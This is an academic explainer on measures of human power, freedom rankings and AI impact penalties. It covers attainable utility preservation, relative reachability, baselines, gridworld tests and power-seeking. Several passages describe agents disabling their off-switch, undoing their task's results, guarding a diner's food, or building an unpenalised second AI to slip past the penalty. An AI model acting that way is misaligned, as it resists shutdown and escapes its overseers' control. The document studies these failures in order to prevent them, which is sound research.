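The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The table compares human power at that value with empowerment in five simple situations. In each, the person chooses once, and each possible outcome is a separate goal. The figures leave out discounting and any goal already met at the start.

| Situation | Empowerment | Human power (ζ = 2) |
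|---|---|---|
| Choice of four certain outcomes | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Choice of two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Choice of two coin tosses, one between A and B, the other between C and D | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| No influence, and the outcome is always A | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| No influence, and a lottery picks one of four outcomes | 0 bits | −2 bits |

With the coin tosses, the person can reach each of the four outcomes half the time. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, the four squares add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because an observer who sees the outcome can always tell which coin the person chose. For a single choice by someone who makes no mistakes, Heitzig and Potham prove that human power at ζ = 2 is at least as large as a modified empowerment, which subtracts the uncertainty left once the action is known:

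max over *p*(*x*) of [*I*(*X*; *Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)].

Here *I* is mutual information. The two are equal in all five rows of the table, so in these cases human power is empowerment with a penalty for unpredictability.

The last two rows come from a footnote to the 2025 paper. A person without any influence scores 0 bits if the world is deterministic, but −log₂ *k* if each of *k* goals comes about with probability 1/*k* whatever they do. Heitzig and Potham argue for setting ζ to 2 because the lowest score is then as far below zero as the highest is above it, and such a lottery can be thought of as a world in which nature has all the power and the person has none. The symmetry is neat, but it's a weak reason for choosing a number that affects how much predictability is worth. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who also allow ζ to be 1, say that small values favour breadth and large ones favour the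 goals a person can reach best. At ζ = 1 the two coin tosses would score 1 bit, the same as two certain outcomes.

There is a case for 1. Suppose a person does not yet know which of the four outcomes they will want, and all four are equally likely. With two certain outcomes, the one they want is available half the time. With the two coin tosses, they choose the coin that could produce the outcome they want, and also succeed half the time. Someone who prefers the certain outcomes must therefore value knowing in advance what they will get. This is reasonable, since people make plans, but it is different from valuing the ability to reach many goals.

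The 2026 paper also requires every state to belong to at least one candidate goal, so some goal always holds and the score can't fall below 0. If the starting state is a goal by itself, the fixed outcome scores 1 bit and the lottery 0.32 bits. The gap is narrower, but a person with no influence still scores higher in a predictable world.

This happens because *C* is the probability that a person reaches a goal when they pursue it, which includes any chance they would have had anyway. In Barry's terms, *C* is the sum of luck and decisiveness. Subtracting the luck, which is the chance that the goal comes about when the person does nothing, would give a capability of 0 to a goal that was certain to come about. That would violate the axiom that capability is zero only for goals the person has no chance of reaching.

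### Mistakes and long menus

Human power depends on whether a person knows how to reach a goal, which the usual formula for empowerment ignores. The prisoner with 100 keys and time to try only one has an empowerment of 1 bit, even if they have to guess. Suppose the two candidate goals are to end up outside or inside. A prisoner who knows the right key can reach either for certain, so their human power is also 1 bit. A prisoner who has to guess can stay inside for certain but gets outside with probability 0.01, so their human power is log₂(1 + 0.0001), which is nearly 0.

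The same feature means that extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose every option on a menu meets a different goal, and for any goal the person is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one (β = 2 in the model above). They get what they want 60 per cent of the time with six options, but only 13 per cent with 50. If ζ is 2, their power is 0 bits with one option, 0.63 with two and 1.09 with six, but −0.22 with 50. In general, Heitzig and Potham find that power is highest with about (exp(β) − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or 6.4 here.

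In this example, a long menu scores worse than a short one because of the preference for reliability. Without it (ζ = 1), the score would keep rising as the menu grew, approaching 2.89 bits despite the mistakes. It is debatable whether the fall should be called a loss of power, since a person who finds 50 options too many could ignore most of them. Real people may not be able to, and if so the goal-conditioned policy should reflect that.

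All of this depends on an accurate model of behaviour. If the AI overestimates people's competence, it will also overestimate their power. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in a world model, particularly about human behaviour.

### The economists' counting rule

Economists had asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer long before anyone proposed human power. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three plausible axioms:

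1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that anyone who accepts these axioms has to rank sets by counting the options. For example, the rooms {A, B} and {C, D} must be equal, whatever they contain. By the first axiom {A} and {C} are equal, so by the third {A, B} and {C, B} are equal. In the same way, {B} and {D} are equal, so {B, C} and {D, C} are equal. Both {A, B} and {C, D} are therefore equal to {B, C}. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle "naive", and other economists have mostly treated the result as a reason to look for different axioms.

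In the simplest case, where each option is a separate goal that the person can either reach for certain or not at all, human power equals the logarithm of the number of options, so it gives the same ranking as the counting rule. It improves on the counting rule by allowing for chance, delay and mistakes. If the door to a room works only half the time, the counting rule has to count the room fully or leave it out, while human power at ζ = 2 counts it as a quarter of a goal.

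Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call it "uncontroversial" that adding options never reduces freedom, but adding options does reduce human power when the menu becomes too long for the person choosing. There is some evidence that people see menus this way. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, cite an experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which people valued a menu less than its best option alone, possibly because they feared choosing wrongly.

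### Options nobody would want

The main objection to counting options is that many worthless options give a person little freedom. Ferreira and colleagues compare a menu with only a rotten apple to one with only a good apple, which offer equal freedom under the counting rule.

The objection applies to human power as well, because the axiom that only the capabilities matter rules out treating any goal as more important than another. The single parent in the earlier example can feed her family or care for her children at home, but not both. If the candidate goals are to do only the first, only the second, both or neither, she can reach three of the four, and her power is 1.58 bits. Someone with decent social provision can reach all four and has 2 bits. The most important fact about her position, that she cannot do both, lowers her score by only 0.42 bits. The other person's score would fall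 by the same amount if they lost the ability to do neither.

Many economists have concluded that a measure of freedom needs some information about what people prefer. Puppe and Xu propose counting only the "essential" options in a set, meaning those whose removal would reduce the freedom it offers. One way to identify them is to call an option essential if a reasonable person might rank it best. To compare two sets, one pools their options, finds the essential ones in the pool and counts how many each set contains. Since no reasonable person prefers a rotten apple to a good one, the menu with the good apple now offers more freedom.

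However, Puppe and Xu show that their rule can rank sets in a cycle, using an example with the following structure. Suppose that x is a well-paid job, y, z and w are worse-paid versions of it, and u and v are two jobs of other kinds. The set {y, z, w} beats {u, v} by three options to two, and {u, v} beats {x} by two to one. But {x} beats {y, z, w}, because nobody would want the worse versions when x is available, so none of them is essential.

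Human power gives each situation a number, so its rankings cannot be circular. The drawback is that it counts a goal just as much when something better is available as when that goal is the best a person can hope for. Someone who can get any of the jobs x, y, z or w has 2 bits of power, though they would presumably only ever take the one they like best.

People's idea of freedom seems closer to counting options than the economists' objections suggest. In a survey about choosing a hospital, Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare 15 pairs of option sets. Most people judged which set offered more freedom by its size, but when they judged which was better overall, rules based on the quality of the options were more common. In 48 per cent of the relevant cases, people rated the set with more freedom as better overall although its best option was no better, and sometimes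 worse. The survey used hypothetical menus rather than choices with consequences. Still, the results suggest that a count of options can be a fair measure of freedom, which people value, but a poor measure of how well off they are.

### Who chooses the goals, and how finely

Whoever draws up the list of candidate goals can still make the measure depend on the quality of those goals, for example by leaving out goals that nobody would have. The requirement that every state belong to some goal is too weak to prevent this.

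Another way to give extra weight to what matters more is to let goals overlap. Suppose the goals are "eat an apple" and "eat a good apple". A person with only a rotten apple can reach one goal and scores 0 bits, while a person with only a good apple reaches both at once and scores 1 bit, though neither has any choice. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggested that it might be natural to divide the possibilities so that each belongs to exactly one goal. A score of 1 bit would then be a much better sign of a real choice, but goals could no longer overlap to give that extra weight. The 2026 version allows overlaps, so its scores can mix choice with importance.

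How finely the list divides the possibilities matters just as much. Suppose one person can enter only room A, and another can enter B or C. If each room is one goal, the first person has 0 bits and the second has 1 bit. If the list instead treats each of the four corners of A as a separate goal, the first person has 2 bits and the second still has 1, so their ranking reverses even though each can enter the same rooms as before. Economists have the same problem with nearly identical options. Some propose counting similar options only once, but someone then has to decide which ones are similar.

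Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can distort the measure because some goals come in many more variations than others, or are much broader, and that someone could manipulate the list. Taking the goals from language models would not obviously solve this. Such a list would presumably include the most variations on the things people write about most, so a person whose life depends on other things would seem to have less power.

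An appendix to the 2026 paper considers a way to avoid drawing up a list, which is to make every possible state a goal. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had thought single states too specific for complex environments. The attraction is that human power then follows from a single rule that works backwards from the end, with no need to add up goals separately:

2^*I*(*s*) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ Pr(*s*′)^ζ × 2^*I*(*s*′).

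The sum runs over the possible next states, and Pr(*s*′) is the probability that the person reaches *s*′ when they try to.

The rule counts every state a person will pass through, including those they cannot avoid. Someone who can only move through three further states in a fixed order, with γ at 0.9 and ζ at 2, scores log₂(1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.53), or about 1.58 bits, despite never having a choice. The rule also leaves the division of goals to depend on how much detail the modeller includes in the model of the world. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. A model that tracked the dust would give most of the weight to differences nobody cares about. The choice of sensor creates the same difficulty for empowerment.

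## How do impact measures use the ability to reach goals to limit an AI's side effects?

An impact measure is a term in an AI's objective that penalises large or irreversible changes to its surroundings. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind, Oregon State University and UC Berkeley proposed three such measures based on ability. Under each, a change counts as large if it alters how well the AI could reach various goals afterwards. The formulas resemble the one for goal-attainment capability, but they measure the AI's own ability rather than that of the people around it.

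### Indifference to everything except the task

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the AI learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The reward depends only on an achieved goal, getting the box across the room, so the robot earns the point even if it breaks the vase. It therefore has no reason to go around the vase, and if speed also affects the reward, it has a reason to take the shortest route and knock the vase over.

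The designer could deduct points for broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else the robot might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, relate this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. A ban on irreversible actions would be too strict, because nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. They therefore use a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

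total reward = task reward − β × *d*(present state, baseline state).

The measure compares the present situation with the baseline, *d* is the size of the deviation from that baseline, and β sets how much the deviation matters. With a suitable β, the robot breaks the eggs because it can't otherwise earn the reward for the omelette, but it walks round the vase because breaking it would save only a few steps.

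### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of the expected value of γ^*N*,

where *N* is the number of steps the AI takes to get from *x* to *y*. This is the goal-attainment capability of an agent that never makes mistakes, for a goal that contains only the state *y*. If γ is 1, it is the probability of ever getting there.

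The simplest penalty is 1 − *R*(present; baseline), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. However, any irreversible action raises this penalty to its maximum of 1. A robot that has broken one vase then has no reason to spare the other 99. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

*d* = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(present; *s*), 0).

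Suppose that the only things that can change are two vases, each either intact or broken, and that γ is 1. While both vases are intact, the robot can reach all four possible states. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75.

The penalty now grows with the damage, but not in proportion. With 100 vases, the penalty for breaking *k* of them is 1 − 2^−*k*, so the first adds 0.5 and the other 99 together add slightly less than that. This happens because the formula treats every combination of broken and intact vases as a separate goal. If there were instead one goal per vase, keeping it intact, every breakage would add 0.01. As with human power, the result depends heavily on the list of goals. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, and perhaps learning the weights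 from human feedback.

They also explain why a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some damage. Empowerment can stay the same when one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable. For example, an agent could swap a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase and lose no empowerment, even though the vase then falls off the end and breaks. Relative reachability compares the states one by one and counts only the losses, so making another state reachable cannot cancel the loss of the vase.

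### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured an AI's ability to do well on reward functions instead of its ability to reach states. They assumed that designers often get the reward wrong at first and correct it after seeing the AI make mistakes. Correcting a factory robot's reward is useless if the robot has already wrecked the equipment it needs. But if the robot stays able to do well on many arbitrary reward functions, it will probably stay able to do well on the right one, even though nobody has written that one down.

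The formula uses Q-values. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward that the AI could collect under reward function *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and acted optimally from then on. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing (∅):

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The AI then receives its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where the scale is the sum of the values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) and λ plays the same role as β. Suppose the AI could collect 10 under each of two auxiliary reward functions if it did nothing now. If pushing a crate into a corner reduces one of these values to 4, the penalty is 6 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the AI loses about 0.2 points.

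In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal usually ended the episode, after which the AI could collect nothing under any auxiliary reward function. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the scale, which reduced a task reward of 1 to 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative, so the AI never finished the task.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that the AI is penalized as much for gaining ability as for losing it. Turner and colleagues included them to discourage the AI from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers will switch the AI off unless it disables the switch. Once off, it can collect no reward, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this increase. But, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalizing gains can also discourage an AI from making desirable changes.

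If there is one auxiliary reward function for each state, and only losses count, the measure becomes relative reachability. But Turner and colleagues prevented side effects in a small test world with five randomly generated functions, far fewer than one per state. They took this as evidence that the ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to reach others. Turner said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he had not known in 2019 why this happened, and that trying to find out led to his research on power, including the measure called POWER.

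### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason that side effects matter, which is that people may want the AI to do something else in the same place later. A robot that breaks the vase today cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. They imagine that someone will draw a second task at random once the first is done, and give the AI an auxiliary reward for being well placed to do it:

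auxiliary reward(*s*) = β × *D* × Σ *F*(*i*) × the expected value of γ^*N*ᵢ(*s*).

Each task *i* is to reach a particular state. *F*(*i*) is the probability of drawing task *i*, and *N*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of steps the AI would need to reach that state from *s*. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then.

In this form, the reward gives the AI a reason to keep everything available, including food that somebody is about to eat. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. By their definition, the auxiliary reward gives the AI an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, the AI could earn more than it would by following its default policy, such as doing nothing. Their simplest example has two states, which we can think of as an uneaten dish and an eaten one. By default, a diner irreversibly eats the dish at the next step, but the AI can stop the diner. If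 γ is 0.99, the AI earns more by doing so, unless future tasks that need the dish eaten are at least 100 times as likely as those that need it uneaten.

To remove this incentive, they added an imaginary second agent that has followed the default policy since the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the AI gets its reward only when both have finished, so the exponent on γ becomes the larger of their two step counts. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the second agent needs three steps. If the AI needs five steps, its reward is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If it needs only one, its reward is 0.9^3, or about 0.73, because it has to wait for the second agent. If the second agent cannot do the task, the AI gets no reward even if it can do the task itself, so it gains nothing by guarding the dish.

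Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, this version never gives the AI an incentive to interfere, and its incentives are the same as those of relative reachability. They leave worlds that involve chance to later research.

### What should the AI's world be compared with?

All three measures need a baseline, and each of the usual choices creates a problem.

| Baseline | The present is compared with | Problem |
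|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the AI began | The AI gains by preventing changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | The AI can gain by undoing the results of its own task |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the AI had done nothing at the last step | The AI may have no reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion |

Using the starting state as the baseline can lead the AI to interfere with the diner's food. The inaction baseline avoids this, because the diner would have eaten the food without the AI too, but it can lead to offsetting. Suppose an AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the AI, so the AI keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. It can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the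 belt. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave a more alarming example, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It penalizes the AI once for each change, when the AI acts. To include delayed effects, they simulate what happens after the AI acts and after it does nothing, with no further action by the AI in either case, and compare the results.

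This removes good offsetting as well as bad. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the front door open. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulation. From then on the broken vase is what happens by default, so the agent gets no credit for closing the door. Turner added on AXRP that his own measure makes this worse, since saving the vase would be a further change in ability and would bring a second penalty.

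Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, propose a way to distinguish the two kinds of offsetting. An AI should not undo the consequences of completing its task, but may undo the effects of steps it took along the way, such as opening a door. No baseline they knew of made this distinction. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested allowing all offsetting and rewarding the AI in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that an AI that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

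Researchers also disagree about whether the baseline has to be safe. If an AI is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a measure that uses doing nothing as its baseline doesn't penalize the AI for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be a policy that does no harm, which is hard to design for tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues intended their baseline only to represent what happens by default, since the AI does not cause those outcomes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes baselines in this literature as reference points for measuring impact, not standards for judging performance. This view works for a robot tidying a room, but if an AI is already driving and lets go of the wheel, it's hard to accept that it didn't cause the resulting crash.

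### The gridworld tests

The researchers tested their measures in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five, in which the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet that was on its way to somebody. An ordinary agent did the first three. The agent with attainable utility preservation did none of them, provided it had a model of the world to plan ahead with. A version without a model disabled the off-switch, because the effect came too late for a one-step comparison to detect.

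An agent with relative reachability failed two of the five tests, disabling the switch in one and putting the vase back in the other. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to the measure's baseline and to its counting only losses. An agent with their own measure also put the vase back when they used the inaction baseline, and disabled the switch when they counted only losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their design choices.

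Krakovna and colleagues found similar results in their tests. With the simple penalty for being unable to return to the baseline, the agent pushed a box into a corner whichever baseline they used, because moving the box in any direction brought the maximum penalty. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility avoided this with every baseline, but they took a diner's sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state.

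In the 2020 tests, an agent with the future-task reward took the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, the same reward cut the average number of side effects from 2 per episode to 0. With three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the reward.

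The researchers built these worlds to find out whether particular design choices cause particular failures, and the results are good evidence that they do. They are much weaker evidence about whether a designer could use such a penalty safely. In the 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight β for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. Outside a gridworld, nobody has those preferences in a form that a program can use for scoring. In 2020 they used a more practical rule and chose the highest β that still let the agent finish its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that if a designer starts with a high β and lowers it step by step, the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

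### A robot locks a door

The person in the hallway can enter any of the four rooms. A robot is tidying the rooms and carries an electronic key that opens every door as the robot approaches. When it finishes room B, it locks the door to keep B tidy, but the person has no key.

The robot can still go wherever it could before, in the same number of steps. If the auxiliary reward functions concern where the robot is and what it does there, every *Q*ᵢ is the same after locking the door as after doing nothing. Every term in the penalty is then 0, so attainable utility preservation gives the robot no reason to leave the door unlocked. The relative reachability penalty without discounting is also 0, because the robot can unlock the door again and still reach every state. Including states in which the person is in B doesn't help, because the robot could bring those about by opening the door, and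 the formula assumes that it would if that were its goal.

With discounting, the robot gets a small penalty because the state "B is unlocked" is now one step away. But it would get about the same penalty for closing a door that anyone could open.

The person, meanwhile, can no longer reach room B. If the four rooms are the candidate goals and we leave out discounting, the person's human power falls from 2 bits to 1.58, and their capability to be in B falls from 1 to 0.

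The penalty can also discourage the robot from helping. Suppose room B starts out locked, and the robot gives the person the only key. The person gains access to B, but the robot loses access and is penalized for losing it.

### When is the AI's ability a fair stand-in?

Filan raised this objection with Turner on AXRP. He said a broken vase seems bad because he can no longer put it on his table, not because the robot can no longer do what it might want with it. He asked whether researchers measure the robot's ability only because it is easier to specify.

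Turner agreed that this was a large part of the reason. Designers know which actions a robot can take, but he did not know how to list the actions available to a person. He also gave a more substantial defence, that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they really want, there is a limit to how much they can lose. In the hallway example, the person could tell the robot to unlock B and would get into the room after a short wait.

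This defence works only if the person knows that B is locked and that the robot can open it, and if the robot is within reach and obeys. What the robot can do also has to match what the person wants to be able to do. Turner's example of a mismatch was a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than a person can. Filan suggested that the measure is more useful the more readily an AI accepts correction, and Turner agreed that it implicitly relies on the AI accepting correction. His measure can make an AI more willing to let people switch it off, but he thought it did little to prevent manipulation. He would not call a sufficiently capable AI correctable just because it had this penalty.

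The AI's ability to reach goals is a reasonable stand-in for people's ability when damage affects everybody in the same way, as when a smashed vase is of no use to either the robot or the person. The AI's ability is a poor stand-in when it has means that people lack, such as keys, passwords, money or strength. The sushi tests showed a case of this, since the agent kept the dish available to itself by taking it from the diner.

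The gap is likely to widen as AI becomes more capable. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call these measures "indexical" because they depend on what the agent itself can attain. They argue that a powerful enough agent can have a large impact and still keep its own options, because it has so many ways to act. For example, an AI that could rebuild a house in an hour would lose almost none of its options by knocking one down. A penalty on gains in ability also has a loophole, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong. The AI can build a second AI that the penalty does not cover, or it might persuade a person to act for it.

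One alternative is to measure changes in the world directly. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising an AI for changing them. The lock on B could be one of these features. But somebody has to decide which features matter and how much. Naiff and Goel explain that an AI that measured impact by displaced mass would count a slight push to the Earth's orbit, after a billion years, as a larger impact than the death of everyone on Earth. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the penalty depends on the mass of the waste, so the AI prefers a little toxic waste to a lot of harmless oxygen.

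Another approach is to count other people's abilities. *Be Considerate* (2021) criticises measures that include only the agent's own future abilities, and describes agents that learn to consider the future welfare and agency of others, with an adjustable weight between themselves and everyone else. This would address the locked door, but the designer would need some way to estimate what other people can do, which is the difficulty Turner wanted to avoid.

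### Later uses of the idea

By 2021 Turner was less hopeful about impact measures for very capable AI. He told AXRP that, even if λ worked perfectly, competing companies would be under pressure to lower it to get more out of their systems. The penalty also doesn't help if training produces an AI that pursues something other than its stated objective. With very capable AI, he worried more about it taking power away from people than about broken vases, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents attainable utility preservation as an approach to that problem.

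Researchers were still reusing parts of these measures in 2025 and 2026. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives in strict order of priority and puts a version of attainable utility preservation fourth, just above the task. Because the AI cannot observe the whole state, this version compares what the AI expects to be attainable given its beliefs. The designer can include access to the off-switch among the things to preserve, so the penalty explicitly covers one human ability. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline in an agent that imagines the consequences of an action before taking it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the weight of the penalty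 as failures occur.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism as Filan, that attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. The paper instead starts with a constraint on harm to the recipient of the AI's care, and uses any other objective only to choose among the actions that satisfy this constraint. Heitzig and Potham depart further from impact measures by making human power the objective itself.

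## How should a measure of ability count goals that have already been achieved?

A person sitting in room A is obviously able to be there. A measure of ability could count this already achieved goal in full, leave it out, or count only what the person can do about it from now on, and researchers have made each of these choices. The choice affects the person's score and whether an AI that protects people's options would let them use those options up.

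### Counting the goal in full or leaving it out

Heitzig and Potham give full credit for a goal that has already been achieved, assigning it a capability of 1. Because they also require every state to belong to some goal, human power never falls below 0 bits. Their derivation also depends on this requirement. They say that without it, the axiom about equal delays would force the measure to give every situation the same score.

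The drawback is that the formula counts a goal as soon as the person reaches it, whether or not they can keep it. Suppose a guard is about to move the occupant of A into the hallway and lock them in there permanently. "Be in A" holds now and counts as 1. "Be in the hallway" will hold after one step, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9 it counts as 0.9. With the exponent ζ at 2, the person's power is log₂(1 + 0.81), or about 0.86 bits. If the guard instead locks them in A, their power is 0 bits. The person has no choice in either case, and the eviction scores higher only because it takes them to a second place.

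Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do the opposite and require that no candidate goal be satisfied at the start. They wanted to know how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, and a goal that was settled before anyone acted would make this exercise trivial. They state that this departs from Heitzig and Potham. Under their rule, all of a person's capabilities can be 0, which makes the person's power minus infinity, the logarithm of 0. This happens to the person locked in A, since the only goal they can satisfy is the one the rule excludes.

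Putting a time in the goal avoids both problems. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the goal "never enter the room" is settled only when the period ends. Similarly, the goal "be in A when the hour is up" is still unsettled for someone who is in A now, provided they could leave. Suppose there are five candidate goals, one for each place a person could be when the hour is up (the hallway or one of the four rooms), and there is no discounting. A person in the hallway and a person in A with the doors open can each attain any of the five, so both have log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A person locked in A has 0 bits, and so does the person the guard is about to evict.

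With timed goals, a measure gives credit for being able to stay in a state, not merely for being in it. This seems closer to what people mean by ability. However, somebody has to choose the deadline, just as somebody has to choose the horizon for empowerment. The states before the deadline also belong to none of these goals, so Heitzig and Potham would have to add other goals to meet their own requirement.

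### Subtracting the present reward

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measured an agent's ability to collect reward instead of its ability to reach sets of states. Their quantity, POWER, is

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions *R* of [*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*. *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward an agent would collect under *R* if it started in *s* and acted optimally. The average weights each reward function by its probability. In the simplest case, the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

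Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent gets this reward for its starting state, which it doesn't control. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for every step spent in A, and γ is 0.9. An agent that starts in A collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. An agent that starts in the hallway arrives one step later and collects 9. Subtracting the reward for the starting state makes both totals 9.

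The factor (1 − γ)/γ is needed because the totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The weights on future steps, γ, γ² and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the inverse turns the total into a weighted average reward per future step. In the example, the factor is 1/9 and both agents have a POWER of 1.

So this convention removes the achieved goal only for the present moment. An agent that can stay in A gets full credit for staying. An example from Turner and colleagues shows how much staying matters. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. If it can settle in either of two states, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. But if it can stay in the first state and only pass through the second, its POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because it can be in the second state at most every other step.

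### The hallway example scored

The table compares the conventions. The person wants to be in A, can always choose to stay where they are, and makes no mistakes. For human power, each state includes the time, so no state recurs, and there are five candidate goals, each of which is to be in a different one of the five places at some point from now on. Empowerment and POWER depend only on the place.

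| Measure | Hallway | In A, doors open | Locked in A | Locked in the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Human power (γ = 0.9, ζ = 2) | 2.08 bits | 1.92 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Human power without the goal that already holds | 1.70 bits | 1.47 bits | −∞ | −∞ |
| Empowerment over one step | 2.32 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment over two steps | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
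| POWER as γ approaches 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the person in the hallway, being in the hallway has a capability of 1 and being in each of the four rooms has a capability of 0.9. The squares add up to 1 + 4 × 0.81 = 4.24, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 2.08 bits. For the person in A with the doors open, being in A has a capability of 1, being in the hallway 0.9, and being in each of the other three rooms, which are two steps away, 0.81. The squares add up to 3.78, which gives 1.92 bits. The two people can reach the same places and differ only in how soon they can get there. If γ is 0.99, their scores are 2.30 and 2.28 bits.

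The empowerment scores are the ones calculated earlier. Over one step they exaggerate the same difference, and over two steps it disappears.

As γ approaches 1, POWER depends only on the best state in which an agent can settle, because the steps spent walking there stop mattering. The average of the largest of *n* random rewards is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 5/6 for five places and 1/2 for one. If γ is 0.9, the hallway still has a POWER of 0.83, but the open room has 0.81, because an agent that prefers B has to spend a step in the hallway first. A locked-in agent scores 1/2 instead of 0 because it still receives the reward of its one state.

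The last two columns differ only in the first row, which shows whether the goal has been achieved. All of the measures of ability give the same score to being locked in the room one wants and being locked in the hallway, because neither person can go anywhere. That is what the measures are meant to do, but almost anyone who had to choose would rather be locked in the room they want.

POWER can distinguish the two locked rooms if the average gives more weight to reward functions that favour A. In the extreme case, if A is certain to give a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the person locked in A has a POWER of 1 and the person locked in the hallway has 0. But a person in the open room also has a POWER of 1, so the measure no longer reflects how many options someone has. Turner and colleagues note that with a suitable choice of rewards, even a dead end can have the highest POWER.

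### The power-seeking theorem

Turner and colleagues defined POWER to examine instrumental convergence, the claim that intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and survival, because these are useful for so many ends.

Suppose an agent stands between two one-way doors. The left door leads to a single room, and the right door leads to a landing with three rooms. Each room gives a different reward per step, either 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, and the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run. The agent should go left only if the left room gives 0.9, which is true in six of the 24 ways to assign the rewards to the rooms. In the other 18, it should go right.

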